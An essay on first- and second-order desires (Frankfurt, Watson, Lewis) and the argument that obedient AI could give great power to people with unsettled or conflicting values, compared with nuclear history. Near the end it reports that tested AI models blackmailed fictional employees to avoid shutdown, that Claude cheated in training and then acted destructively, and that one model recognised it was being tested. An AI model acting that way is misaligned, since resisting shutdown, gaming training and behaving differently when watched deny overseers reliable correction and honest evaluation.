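# Great power before settled values: what people want, what they want to want, and the risk from advanced AI

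## First-order desires, second-order desires and the argument about power

Some writers think the main danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the power it gives to people who have not worked out what they want, and who belong to groups that want incompatible things. These writers worry more about machines that do exactly what people ask than about machines that might do something else, which are the focus of most public discussion of AI's dangers.

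The worry depends on the fact that people can want something and wish they did not. A smoker can reach for a cigarette while wanting to lose the craving. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based a theory of what a person is on this fact in his 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Watson (1982) reprinted the paper in *Free Will*, together with his own objections to it. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, thinks the theory fails but ranks it among the most influential arguments of the past half-century.

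### Frankfurt's three addicts

A desire is a state of mind that shows in what someone does, feels and thinks. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Nora, who desires tea, tends to make herself a cup, feels an urge for one until she gets it, and keeps thinking about it. Frankfurt uses "want" and "desire" interchangeably, and so broadly that a man can want something without feeling anything about it, or while sincerely believing that he does not want it.

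A first-order desire, such as wanting tea, is for something other than a desire. A second-order desire, such as wanting not to want cigarettes, is about one's own desires. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order desires and that some even seem to deliberate, but that only humans reflect on their desires and form second-order ones.

A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure he could not take it if the craving came. Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for the desire that moves someone to act, and he calls a desire that a particular desire be one's will a second-order volition. A man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be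 the one that moves him has a second-order volition. He must already want to concentrate, at least a little, or he would have no such desire to back.

Frankfurt holds that having second-order volitions makes someone a person. He explains why with three drug users who all have the same physiological addiction and will take the drug whatever they think about it.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he acts on the craving instead, he can say without absurdity that the force moving him is not his own, although in a plain sense both desires are his. In *What is it like to be an addict*, the philosopher Owen Flanagan recalls repeatedly telling himself, the people he loved and mental health professionals that he wanted not to use, meaning it, and then using.

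The wanton has the same craving and may have the same inner conflict, but he never asks which desire he wants to win. He may be intelligent enough to plan skilfully how to get the drug, but he has no view on whether his desires are worth having, so he has no stake in the struggle between them and can neither win nor lose it. Frankfurt puts all animals and very young children in this class, and he thinks that adults sometimes act wantonly.

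The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it. Frankfurt argues that the addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to, but that he still takes the drug freely, because he wants to be moved by that craving. Frankfurt defines freedom of action as being free to do what one wants to do, and freedom of the will as being free to want what one wants to want.

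The wanton and the willing addict are important to arguments about technology. A machine that always served its user's strongest desire at the moment would be treating that user as a wanton. The willing addict is at peace with his desires at every level, yet few people would wish his condition on a friend.

### What people "really" want

Discussions of what people really want often confuse four different things: second-order desires, reflective preferences, stated preferences and long-term interests. A reflective preference is what a person still favours after thinking it over with knowledge of the relevant facts. A stated preference is what a person reports when asked, whether or not they have thought about it. Long-term interests are what would make a person's life go well over the years, and people can be wrong about these or never consider them. Two more terms concern behaviour. A momentary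 preference is what a person picks on the spot, whether or not they approve of picking it, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's actions.

For example, a student plays the fiddle in a pub band. Her friends all long for fame, and she has begun to want to want it too. She picked up this wish from them without thinking about what fame is like or what she would have to give up for it. She tells her parents that she hopes for a steady job, because that answer ends their questions about her plans. If she spent a month on the road with a famous musician and thought hard about it afterwards, she might find that she would rather play to forty people who know the tunes. Her hearing is also suffering, and protecting it is very much in her interest, but she has no desires of any order about it.

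Her wish to want fame is a second-order desire, even though she hasn't reflected on it at all. Frankfurt allows for this in a footnote, where he says that someone may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming second-order volitions and give no serious thought to what is at stake. He says these volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

A first-order desire can even be the better guide. Course notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College ask students to find a case in which someone would be more free by acting on a desire they wish they did not have. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) suggests a possible case. He describes people whose attitudes rest only on their upbringing, such as a man who still recoils from divorce although he sees no justification for staying married, or someone with a puritan childhood who judges sexual pleasure worthwhile but still feels inhibited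 about it. The person with the puritan childhood might well wish not to have the sexual desire, and that second-order desire would be the one they had never examined.

Asking people does not settle the matter either. Watson points out that some desires affect a person's judgement while they last. The person says, and perhaps believes, that what he desires is worth having, but once he is calm he regrets having been swayed. A survey taken while the desire lasted could record a sincere answer that he would later reject.

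### Watson's objection and the regress

The confusion would be harmless if second-order desires had special authority in determining what a person really wants, as Frankfurt's account requires. On this account, the unwilling addict is on the side of his desire to refrain because he has a second-order volition in its favour, and this makes that desire more truly his own.

Watson asks why a second-order desire should have any special authority, since it is itself only a desire. To bring it into the addict's conflict is to "increase the number of contenders", and being about another desire doesn't give it a better claim to win. Someone might be a wanton about his second-order desires, with plenty of them but no concern for which prevails. If a second-order desire gets its authority from a third-order desire, the third-order desire needs backing too, and so on without end.

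Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote in 1971 that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop a person from forming desires of ever higher orders, but he denied that the stopping point has to be arbitrary. He argued that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise.

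Watson found this reply either lame or self-defeating. If a decisive commitment is just a refusal to consider any higher-order desires, it is arbitrary. If it is something more, then the explanation rests on the commitment rather than on the orders of desire, and a person could just as well commit himself directly to a course of action. Norris made a similar complaint thirty-five years later. He found a "stopgap air" about decisive commitment and likened it to Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which Russell introduced to keep self-referring expressions from causing contradictions in the foundations of mathematics. He also asked why the higher desire should be binding if nothing may review it, a question Frankfurt leaves open.

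Watson's own account starts from the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither places any value on what they want, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends he would set out, when calm and not deceiving himself, as making up a good and defensible life. Together with his beliefs about the facts, they yield judgements about what to do, and he acts unfreely when something else moves him. On this account, people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they prefer. Their reasons for acting are also reasons for wanting the matching desire to win, so second-order desires come after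 the judgement and get their standing from it.

Frankfurt returned to the problem more than once, and his best-known answer is in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987). There he compares a person deciding what to want with a person checking a sum. Someone who has done the sum twice could go on checking forever. It would be arbitrary to stop because he is tired, but reasonable to stop because he is confident that every further check would give the same result. On this later view, a commitment is decisive when the person makes it in the belief that no further accurate inquiry would change his mind.

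That answers the charge of arbitrariness. It also gives Watson much of what he wanted, because the authority now comes from the person's confidence in how an inquiry would turn out, not from the order of the desire. That confidence can be misplaced, or somebody else can produce it. In the introduction to his anthology, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people from birth to like their lot, might not have effective second-order volitions. It seems they might. He adds in a note that the difficulty counts equally against his own theory, since conditioning could shape what people judge worthwhile as easily as what they want to want. Frankfurt was prepared to accept the result. He imagines that somebody has deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and concludes that both may be fully responsible when the addict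 takes the drug.

Anyone able to alter desires could therefore make a person's first-order and second-order desires agree by changing either one. They could remove the unwilling addict's craving, or they could leave the craving and remove his hatred of it. Either way, he would then be acting on a desire he wanted to act on, and he would have no complaint. Most people think the first change is a cure and the second an outrage, but his desires agree afterwards in both cases, so that agreement can't explain the difference.

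### Lewis: to value something is to desire to desire it

The American philosopher David Lewis thought that a theory of value could be based on second-order desires, with some additions. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposes that to value something is to desire to desire it. He also uses the example of an addict, who desires his high but doesn't value it, because he doesn't desire to desire it. The addict may also value ordinary sober consciousness, even though he has no desire for it, because he wishes he did.

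Lewis wanted valuing to be some kind of desire because the theory then explains why people's values tend to move them. He did not claim that whatever people value is thereby valuable. The summary of the paper in Lewis's 1999 reprint gives the definition in schematic form: the values are exactly those things that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. Putting the two halves together gives

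*x* is a value ⇔ under ideal conditions, we would be disposed to desire to desire *x*.

Lewis's ideal condition was full imaginative acquaintance, which means picturing as vividly and completely as possible what it would be like for the thing in question to come about. This is a form of idealisation, because it replaces a person's actual wants with those they would have under better conditions. The same move recurs in proposals for what an AI should aim at, and it has critics there too. In Lewis's sense, the fiddler values fame because she desires to desire it, but whether fame is a value depends on what she and others like her would desire to desire once they had properly imagined having it. The theory therefore partly escapes Watson's objection, since the second-order desire gets its authority from the ideal conditions, though this works only if those conditions are the right ones.

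Lewis says such a definition has to answer five questions, one of which is who "we" are. This question is awkward because, if two populations would still desire to desire different things after any amount of vivid imagining, the definition gives no single list of values that holds for both. Lewis classed his theory as subjective because it analyses value in terms of people's attitudes, and he was somewhat uneasy about that. He denied that the theory implies different things would have been valuable if people's dispositions had been different, but added that it "comes too close for comfort".

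Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, identifies a different gap. Theories of this kind readily explain why people pursue what they value, but explain much less about why people refuse to do things they regard as forbidden, such as robbing their friends to feed strangers, even when the results would be good. Lewis thought many such limits were legitimate. A complete list of what people want to want might therefore leave out a large part of their morality, and a machine that worked from the list could promote all the right things by means its users would find appalling.

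### The argument about power

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the question to a wide public. The last chapter of Harari's *Sapiens*, a history of humankind, surveys techniques for redesigning living things. One of its examples is the vole, a small rodent. Most species of vole are promiscuous and one is monogamous; geneticists claim to have found the genes responsible, and Harari wonders about humans who are hard-wired to stay faithful. A man who signed up for that treatment would be acting on a desire to desire nobody but his partner. Harari doubts that anyone can halt such research, because its practitioners can always say, truthfully, that they are trying to cure diseases. All that people can do is influence its direction. And since they may soon be able to engineer their own desires, he suggests that the real question is not what we want to become:

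> "What do we want to want?"

Harari adds that readers who are not spooked by this have probably not given it enough thought. In a short afterword, he turns from desires to power. He writes that humans have more power than ever, have little idea what to do with it, and answer to no one. He ends the book by asking whether anything is more dangerous than "dissatisfied and irresponsible gods who don't know what they want".

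Harari was thinking mainly of biotechnology, and he asked a rhetorical question rather than making an argument. But the two passages contain most of the parts of an argument: a new power over desires, a new power over everything else, and no settled view about how to use either. Applied to AI, the argument has the following steps.

1. Advanced AI greatly increases what its users can do, including what they can do to their own desires.
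2. People would disown many of their present wants on reflection.
3. The values of different groups conflict.
4. Some uses of power cannot be undone.

Therefore an AI that obeys perfectly could still bring about a lasting result that people would reject.

The claim about what AI lets people do is empirical, and observers can check it as systems come into use. Much of the power AI gives them is ordinary power to make, persuade, build or destroy, which people can see growing without a theory of desire. Power over desires is less obvious. It is also different because it can disable the judgement needed to notice a mistake. A person who changes what he cares about may lose the ability to regret the change, whereas someone who buys the wrong house can still regret buying it.

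The claim that people would disown many of their present wants is partly psychological. Flanagan's testimony shows that at least some people disown a powerful want even while they act on it. It does not show how common this is outside addiction, and no philosopher's example can supply the evidence needed to justify the word "many". The claim is also partly philosophical, because it depends on what counts as reflection, how long it lasts, which facts the person has in view, and why the reflective verdict should outrank the everyday one. Watson's objection concerns this last point. If second-order desires had authority of their own, a machine could ask people what they want to want and act on the answer. Since they do not, a machine that did this would sometimes act on a wish that someone had picked up from friends. The argument still holds despite the objection, because it requires only that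 people would reject some of what they now want after thinking properly about it, which Frankfurt, Watson and Lewis can all accept.

Different groups' values clearly conflict today, which raises two difficult questions. The first is whether people who start with different values would come to hold the same ones after reflecting on them, which is called convergence. This is an empirical question in principle, but no one has run the experiment, and the answer depends on what reflection includes. The second is how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking or decision, which is the problem of aggregation. Facts about what each person wants do not settle this, because choosing a method means making a choice about fairness.

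The claim that some uses of power have permanent effects is empirical, and its weakest form is certainly true, since extinction is permanent. The argument is most worrying when the permanent effect is a set of values or institutions that no one can change, which writers on the subject call lock-in. The willing addict is a small-scale example, because he guards his craving and would restore it if it faded. A society that had adjusted its own wants in the same spirit would stay as it was without a tyrant, because its members would want to keep it that way.

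Two different arguments lead to the conclusion, because "people would reject" can refer to different people. In the first, those who gave the orders come to regret them, because they acted on wants they would have disowned and the result is permanent. In the second, those who gave the orders have thought carefully, stand by their values, and permanently impose them on everyone else without ever regretting it. More time for thought is a good way to prevent regret, but it does little to prevent imposition unless reflection also brings people's values closer together. Long reflection may instead make a group surer that it is right.

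An obedient AI produces the bad result only if someone gives the order before the reflection has happened and nothing else, such as a law, a rival or hesitation, prevents it. The four steps don't cover these conditions, so they support only the possibility of that result and not any estimate of its probability. They also don't show that this is the main danger of AI, which would require comparing it with all the others. Greater power can also work in people's favour. An unwilling addict with a capable and obedient assistant might at last get rid of his craving, and people who wanted to examine their values could ask a machine to help. The argument is compatible with all of this, since its claim is only that nothing about obedience makes the good uses come before the irreversible ones.

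### How this differs from an AI that disobeys

Brian Kateman, who co-founded an organisation that campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, argued in a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *The real AI nightmare* (2024), that people should be more afraid of AI that does what humans want than of AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Nearly all talk of AI risk, he wrote, concerns the second kind, and companies were spending heavily to prevent it. He pointed out that humans want different things, and that few readers would welcome an AI that was faithful to Vladimir Putin's or Kim Jong Un's vision of an ideal world.

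The two dangers call for different remedies. If a machine disobeys, engineers can look for the fault, train the system differently, watch it more closely or switch it off. These remedies are little use when a machine causes a disaster by doing exactly what people meant it to do, because there is no fault to find and the people who control the off switch may be pleased with what is happening. Better engineering could even add to this danger, because a reliable machine lets people act on their wants with less delay and fewer accidents, and a delay sometimes gives them time to change their minds. Kateman makes this last point about factory farming, arguing that more automation leaves fewer moments when a sympathetic person might step in. Companies in that industry are already testing AI systems that feed and monitor animals.

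Disobedience remains just as much of a worry. The same system could follow some orders that its users will regret and ignore others that they would have stood by. Users who regret an order in time to change it also need a system that will accept a new one, so correcting these mistakes depends on work on obedience.

Even if an AI is built to serve something better than what people happen to want, rather than to obey them, someone has to decide what that requires, and other people will disagree. Kateman proposes an AI that would act in the interest of all beings that can feel pleasure or pain, and he accepts that it would sometimes, even often, go against human wishes. He says such an AI might destroy "nonessential ecosystems" so that fewer wild animals suffer. Many people would reject that, including many who care about animals as much as he does, and they could not bring the ecosystems back.

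## Nuclear weapons: power gained before agreement on its use

The history of nuclear weapons is the nearest thing to a test of the argument about power, since the history of advanced AI is still unfinished. Within a few years of 1945, two governments that wanted incompatible things could each destroy the other's cities. They had agreed on almost no rules for the new weapon, and the world might never have recovered from a large enough war.

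### From Icarus to the time of perils

The worry predates nuclear weapons. In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) replied to a cheerful book by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane about what science could do for human happiness. Russell said that long experience of statesmen made him fear that science would instead serve the power of dominant groups. In the book's conclusion, since reprinted as *Must the progress of science be a boon to mankind*, he argued that the strongest passions people feel as groups are hatred of other groups and rivalry with them, so anything that helps them act on those passions is bad. He did not think the trouble was that people fail to know what they want. The only solid hope he saw was for one group, perhaps the United States, to dominate the world and gradually turn its rule into an orderly world government, though he added that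 the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the worry to machines in a 1960 article for *Science*. He wrote that if people start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He imagined a machine that learns to plan a war as if it were a game. The machine might win on points but sacrifice everything its owners cared about, including their country's survival.

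The best-known version of this worry comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined many planets on which intelligent creatures invent world-altering technology. Some limit its use and survive what he called the time of perils, while the others perish. He thought humans had become powerful without becoming "commensurately wise".

### What Ord means by wisdom

The philosopher Toby Ord built *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's whole future, around Sagan's remark. His talk *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't* (2020) begins with the 2,000 centuries that humans have survived. The risk of extinction from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers must be fairly low, because at even 1% per century, the odds of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. Over that time people gained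 power by working together and passing on what they learned, and in 1945 they became powerful enough that they might destroy themselves. Ord calls the period since then the precipice, and says that wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all".

He uses "wisdom" to mean something like good character in humanity as a whole. He compares the species to an adolescent who takes risks with the rest of his life while thinking only about the next few hours. On that scale, a four-year election cycle is about four hours. Humanity most needs prudence and patience, and the book also lists self-discipline, compassion, fairness and unity, among other virtues. A group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not.

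This kind of wisdom is different from knowing what one wants. Someone can be prudent while undecided about almost everything that matters to them, and the indecision may even make them more prudent. Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and decide which future is best later, during a period of thought he calls the long reflection. His claim is therefore that humanity's power has grown faster than its caution. Evidence for this does not automatically support the separate claim that humanity has gained power before settling its values.

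Ord's estimates are for an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would count, and so would a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dystopia, which is a form of lock-in. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the figures he published in 2020:

| Source of risk | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next hundred years |
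|---|---|
| All sources together | 1 in 6 |
| AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural dangers | less than 1 in 2,000 |

At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years, which is why Ord calls the situation unsustainable. But these estimates are considered judgements, because there is no series of past catastrophes to count. The reviewer notes that someone more sceptical of estimates based on so little evidence could put the overall risk at one in 1,000. The nuclear figure covers only a nuclear war that ends humanity's prospects, and the chance of any nuclear war is much higher.

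In his estimate for AI, Ord was chiefly concerned with a system that surpasses people in every respect and has goals at odds with their flourishing. His one in ten is mostly an estimate of the danger from AI that does not do what people want, so it is not the probability that obedient AI leads to disaster.

### The record since 1945

Governments tried early on to agree on rules for atomic energy. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control its dangerous stages, from the uranium mines onwards. The authority would inspect every country and punish violators, and no state could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs banned and destroyed first, with controls afterwards. Either order required one side to make itself vulnerable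 and trust the other. By the end of the year the talks had deadlocked, although both governments would have said that they wanted to avoid an atomic war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Historians still argue about whether either government would have accepted any workable plan.

Knowledge also lagged behind power. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would do nothing. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Nielsen notes that eight years earlier physicists had calculated whether such an explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, and he is glad that the mistake was not in that calculation.

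In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Neither man had changed the other's mind about communism. At the height of the crisis, American destroyers dropped warning charges around a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By the usual account, its captain wanted to fire and a senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Nielsen credits Arkhipov and Petrov each with stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange. That may be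 a little strong, since other people would still have had to decide to escalate, but both episodes were dangerous.

After the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line between their capitals and banned most nuclear tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, then limits on long-range missiles. Nielsen gives some of the credit to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides discussed nuclear dangers. Joseph Rotblat, who co-founded the conferences, was the only physicist to leave the American bomb project once it was clear that Germany was not building a bomb. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Existing warheads could still destroy every city with more than 100,000 people. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

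### Values, institutions or luck

There is little evidence that clearer values prevented nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how people should live until the Soviet Union ceased to exist. They shared a wish to survive, but they already had that wish in 1946, when they failed to agree on international control of nuclear weapons.

The norm against using nuclear weapons is the best candidate for a change in values. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union gave up in Afghanistan, all without using nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. Each had to consider what the other superpower might do, but fear of retaliation is only part of the explanation. Leaders also seem to have come to regard nuclear weapons as something one does not use. Nolan objected to Lewis that theories of what people value explain their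 refusals poorly, and here a refusal accounts for much of the restraint. Governments with opposed goals could share this prohibition without agreeing on a common goal.

Institutions have a stronger claim. Deterrence requires only that each side value its own survival and believe the other could strike back. Treaties required a little more, mostly that each side accept inspection in exchange for inspecting the other. Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. But physical constraints also helped the treaties work. The American weapons designer Ted Taylor said he knew a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it, and his remarks led at least two people to work out plausible designs. Nielsen points out that the bottleneck is the enriched uranium or plutonium, which the nuclear states control fairly well.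 Inspectors can look for the large factories that produce these materials much more easily than they can look for knowledge of how to design a bomb.

The rest was luck, and the record does not show how much. If the chance of nuclear war had been one in a hundred every year, the world would still have had about a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without one. At one in a thousand, the chance would have been about 92%. The absence of nuclear war therefore favours the lower estimate by only about two to one, so people who started out believing the higher one have little reason to change their minds. There is also a selection effect, because a civilisation that had destroyed itself would not be examining its record.

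In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, asked whether humanity could survive technology. He thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, that a general cure was unlikely, and that he could see safety only in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" (quoted in Nielsen 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). That describes the years since fairly well. People survived with great power and unsettled values because they found rules that each side could accept for its own reasons, the key material was scarce, and some of them hesitated. This weakens any claim that humanity must settle its values before it can safely hold great power, though one case with several near misses does not show that holding such power with unsettled values is safe.

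### Thorstad's doubt about growing wisdom

Sagan and Ord both suggest that the danger will pass if humanity grows wiser. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect this. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model. Suppose every century of human life has the value *v*, and the risk of extinction in each century is *r*. Then the expected value of the future is

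*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, because people will probably not be around for long. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 centuries. Reducing the risk in this century alone by a fraction *f* adds *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. Halving it is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. So people who think the risk is high and will stay high cannot claim that reducing it this century has astronomical value.

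They can claim this only if the risk will soon fall sharply. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk stayed at 20% for a while and then fell two-hundredfold, to 0.1%. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life. If it lasts ten centuries, the cut is worth less than three, and if it lasts fifty, about a tenth of a century. Yet people who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful.

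Thorstad finds the suggestion that growing wisdom could bring about such a fall thin on details, and tries to supply some. One possibility is unity, since a united humanity would care about everyone's safety, while a single country cares mainly about its own people. But for a country with 5% of the world's population, uniting everyone would multiply the number of people it cares about by only twenty, and for India or China, each with more than 15%, by less than seven. Another possibility is patience. Some countries have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, and these have done some good on climate policy, but Thorstad expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

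He thinks more highly of an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. He has doubts about this argument too, because its model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their resources in the best way, although each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

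The best reply on Ord's behalf is that his talk presents two possible futures without predicting which will happen. Humanity either brings the risk down and keeps it down, or goes on rolling the dice until it loses. Ord also told Andy Fitch in an interview that humanity could gain wisdom, prudence and patience only through new institutions, and he suggested legislative seats for people who represent future generations.

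The nuclear record supports Ord here more than those seats do. Test bans and controls on uranium lowered the danger without anybody becoming twenty times more caring. Thorstad's calculation measures how much more a united humanity would care about its safety. But governments that already care a great deal about safety can be stuck in an arms race because they cannot trust each other to disarm, and a treaty with inspections can get them out of it without changing what they want. Ord told Fitch, however, that ruling out war between great powers might remove a tenth of the century's risk, which is well short of a two-hundredfold fall. So the reply shows that people can lower the risk without first becoming wise, but not that they will, and on that point Thorstad's criticism stands. That criticism does not undermine the argument about power, which is only that the danger exists now.

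### How AI differs from the bomb

A nuclear bomb can be used to destroy things or to threaten destruction, but it cannot run a factory, govern a province or persuade anyone. The norm against using it was therefore fairly easy to keep, because a government that never set off a bomb gave up very little in ordinary life. Governments and companies want to use AI every day, for purposes that most people approve of, so a rule against using it at all would mean giving up a great deal, and a narrower rule would require constant decisions about which uses to allow.

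In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay whose title comes from a scene in the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*. He expects AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thinks it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for such power. He sorts the dangers into five groups: AI pursuing its own aims, people using it to destroy, people using it to seize power, economic upheaval, and side effects of very fast progress. He worries much more about established powers using AI to take control than about lone attackers.

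One of Amodei's reasons recalls Arkhipov and Petrov. Autocrats today need other people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. An army of AI-controlled drones would need very few people, and Amodei's main fear about such weapons is too few "fingers on the button". An obedient machine in Arkhipov's place would not have argued with the captain. Nuclear forces have already moved some way toward relying on fewer people. Nielsen cites the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, which was designed to ensure a retaliatory launch even if the country's leaders were dead.

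Deterrence may not carry over either. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might find and strike the submarines that guarantee retaliation, or attack the satellites that detect a launch. A government might also gain control of another country through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment at which a nuclear threat would make sense. It would be harder to tell when a population's opinions had stopped being its own than to recognize a nuclear explosion, and the people concerned might be the last to notice, like the willing addict. Amodei imagines an AI that knows someone for years and uses that knowledge to shape all of their opinions. He also describes a life that goes well but isn't free, because an AI tells the person what to do and say at every moment.

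Advanced chips limit who can build powerful AI somewhat as enriched uranium limits who can build nuclear weapons, and Amodei wants democracies to deny China the chips. But once a developer releases a trained model, anyone can copy it. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent only a few hundred dollars further training an openly available language model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

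Amodei's remedies include laws that force companies to disclose what they find, limits on what democracies may do with AI at home, and an international taboo on mass surveillance and propaganda by powerful AI. He would class some of these uses as crimes against humanity. The taboo follows the nuclear precedent that depended least on shared goals, but it would be harder to police than a ban on setting off bombs because a government can watch or persuade its own citizens without outsiders noticing. He also hopes that the United States and its allies will gain a commanding lead and use it to contain autocracies. Russell expressed a similar hope in 1924, then partly withdrew it in the next sentence. Amodei runs a company that would profit from such a lead, though he lists AI companies among the actors that the public should watch. He thinks the odds of success are good if people act decisively,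 but the rest of his essay gives little evidence that institutions are ready, and he complains that the money at stake has made even simple measures hard to adopt.

Unlike a nuclear bomb, AI can also help the people trying to prevent a disaster. It can speed up vaccine design and look for weaknesses in software before attackers find them. This is an advantage over 1945, but it does not guarantee that defence will keep up with attack. Amodei notes that a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine campaign has to reach enormous numbers of people quickly.

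### Which danger is central?

Nielsen (2025) goes further than Amodei, arguing in *ASI existential risk* that the root of the problem is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would create, whether people or machines hold it. ASI means AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Nielsen notes that a deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to modern electronics and also to the atomic bomb. ASI would speed up discovery, and some of the discoveries might be "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the possibility that such technologies exist the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but other people will build systems that don't refuse, and armies will want them. The world could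 therefore still be very dangerous even if AI systems are obedient.

Nielsen thinks that much of the work on making AI do what people intend has increased the danger, because it makes AI products pleasant to use and easy to sell. That brings in money and speeds up the arrival of more powerful systems. In a postscript, he compares the field to a swimmer who trains for the Olympics by building up his arms, which helps for a while but makes him a worse swimmer if it becomes his only aim.

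This supports the claim that power is dangerous, but gives less support to the claim about unsettled values. Nielsen gives the example of a user in a doomsday cult who asks for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. The cultist may have thought about it for years, and may both want it and want to want it. If one person in a million were like him, there would be about 8,000 of them, and the danger would remain however carefully everyone else had reflected. The remedy would have to be better defences or tighter control of dangerous materials and knowledge.

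The argument also has weak points. No one knows whether recipes for ruin exist, and Nielsen admits that belief in them depends heavily on a person's training. He describes the debate as still at the stage of toy models. A world that relied on AI to run its robots and power stations could also lose control to it without anyone discovering a new weapon. Nielsen would count that as another case of too much concentrated power. Perhaps it is, but "power" then covers two problems that need different solutions, because controls on laboratory equipment would not stop an AI that already ran the power stations.

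Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about these risks, put a different problem first. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) called choosing an AI's goal a life-or-death problem, but "not the life-or-death problem". His own proposal was that the AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. He thought the hard part was designing a system that keeps pursuing any intended goal without wiping out humanity on the way. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Unless someone solves that design problem, the designers' wishes will not affect what happens, so debating the best goal is premature. He suspected that people argue about goals so much because goals are easy to argue about, just as it is easier to explain why one wants to fly to London than to explain how a Boeing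 747 works.

Events have made his worry harder to dismiss. Amodei reports that in tests his company's models, and those of every other major developer, sometimes blackmailed fictional employees to avoid being shut down. Critics call such tests artificial. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps, and cites an experiment in real production training environments. Anthropic told its model, Claude, not to cheat but trained it where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and then behaved destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The company fixed this by changing the instructions to permit the cheating. Tests before release may miss such problems, because one version of Claude could sometimes recognise that it was being tested. These results show that developers cannot yet count on obedience, which is a premise of the argument about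 power. They do not prove that more capable systems will try to take over, and Amodei rejects the idea that this is inevitable.

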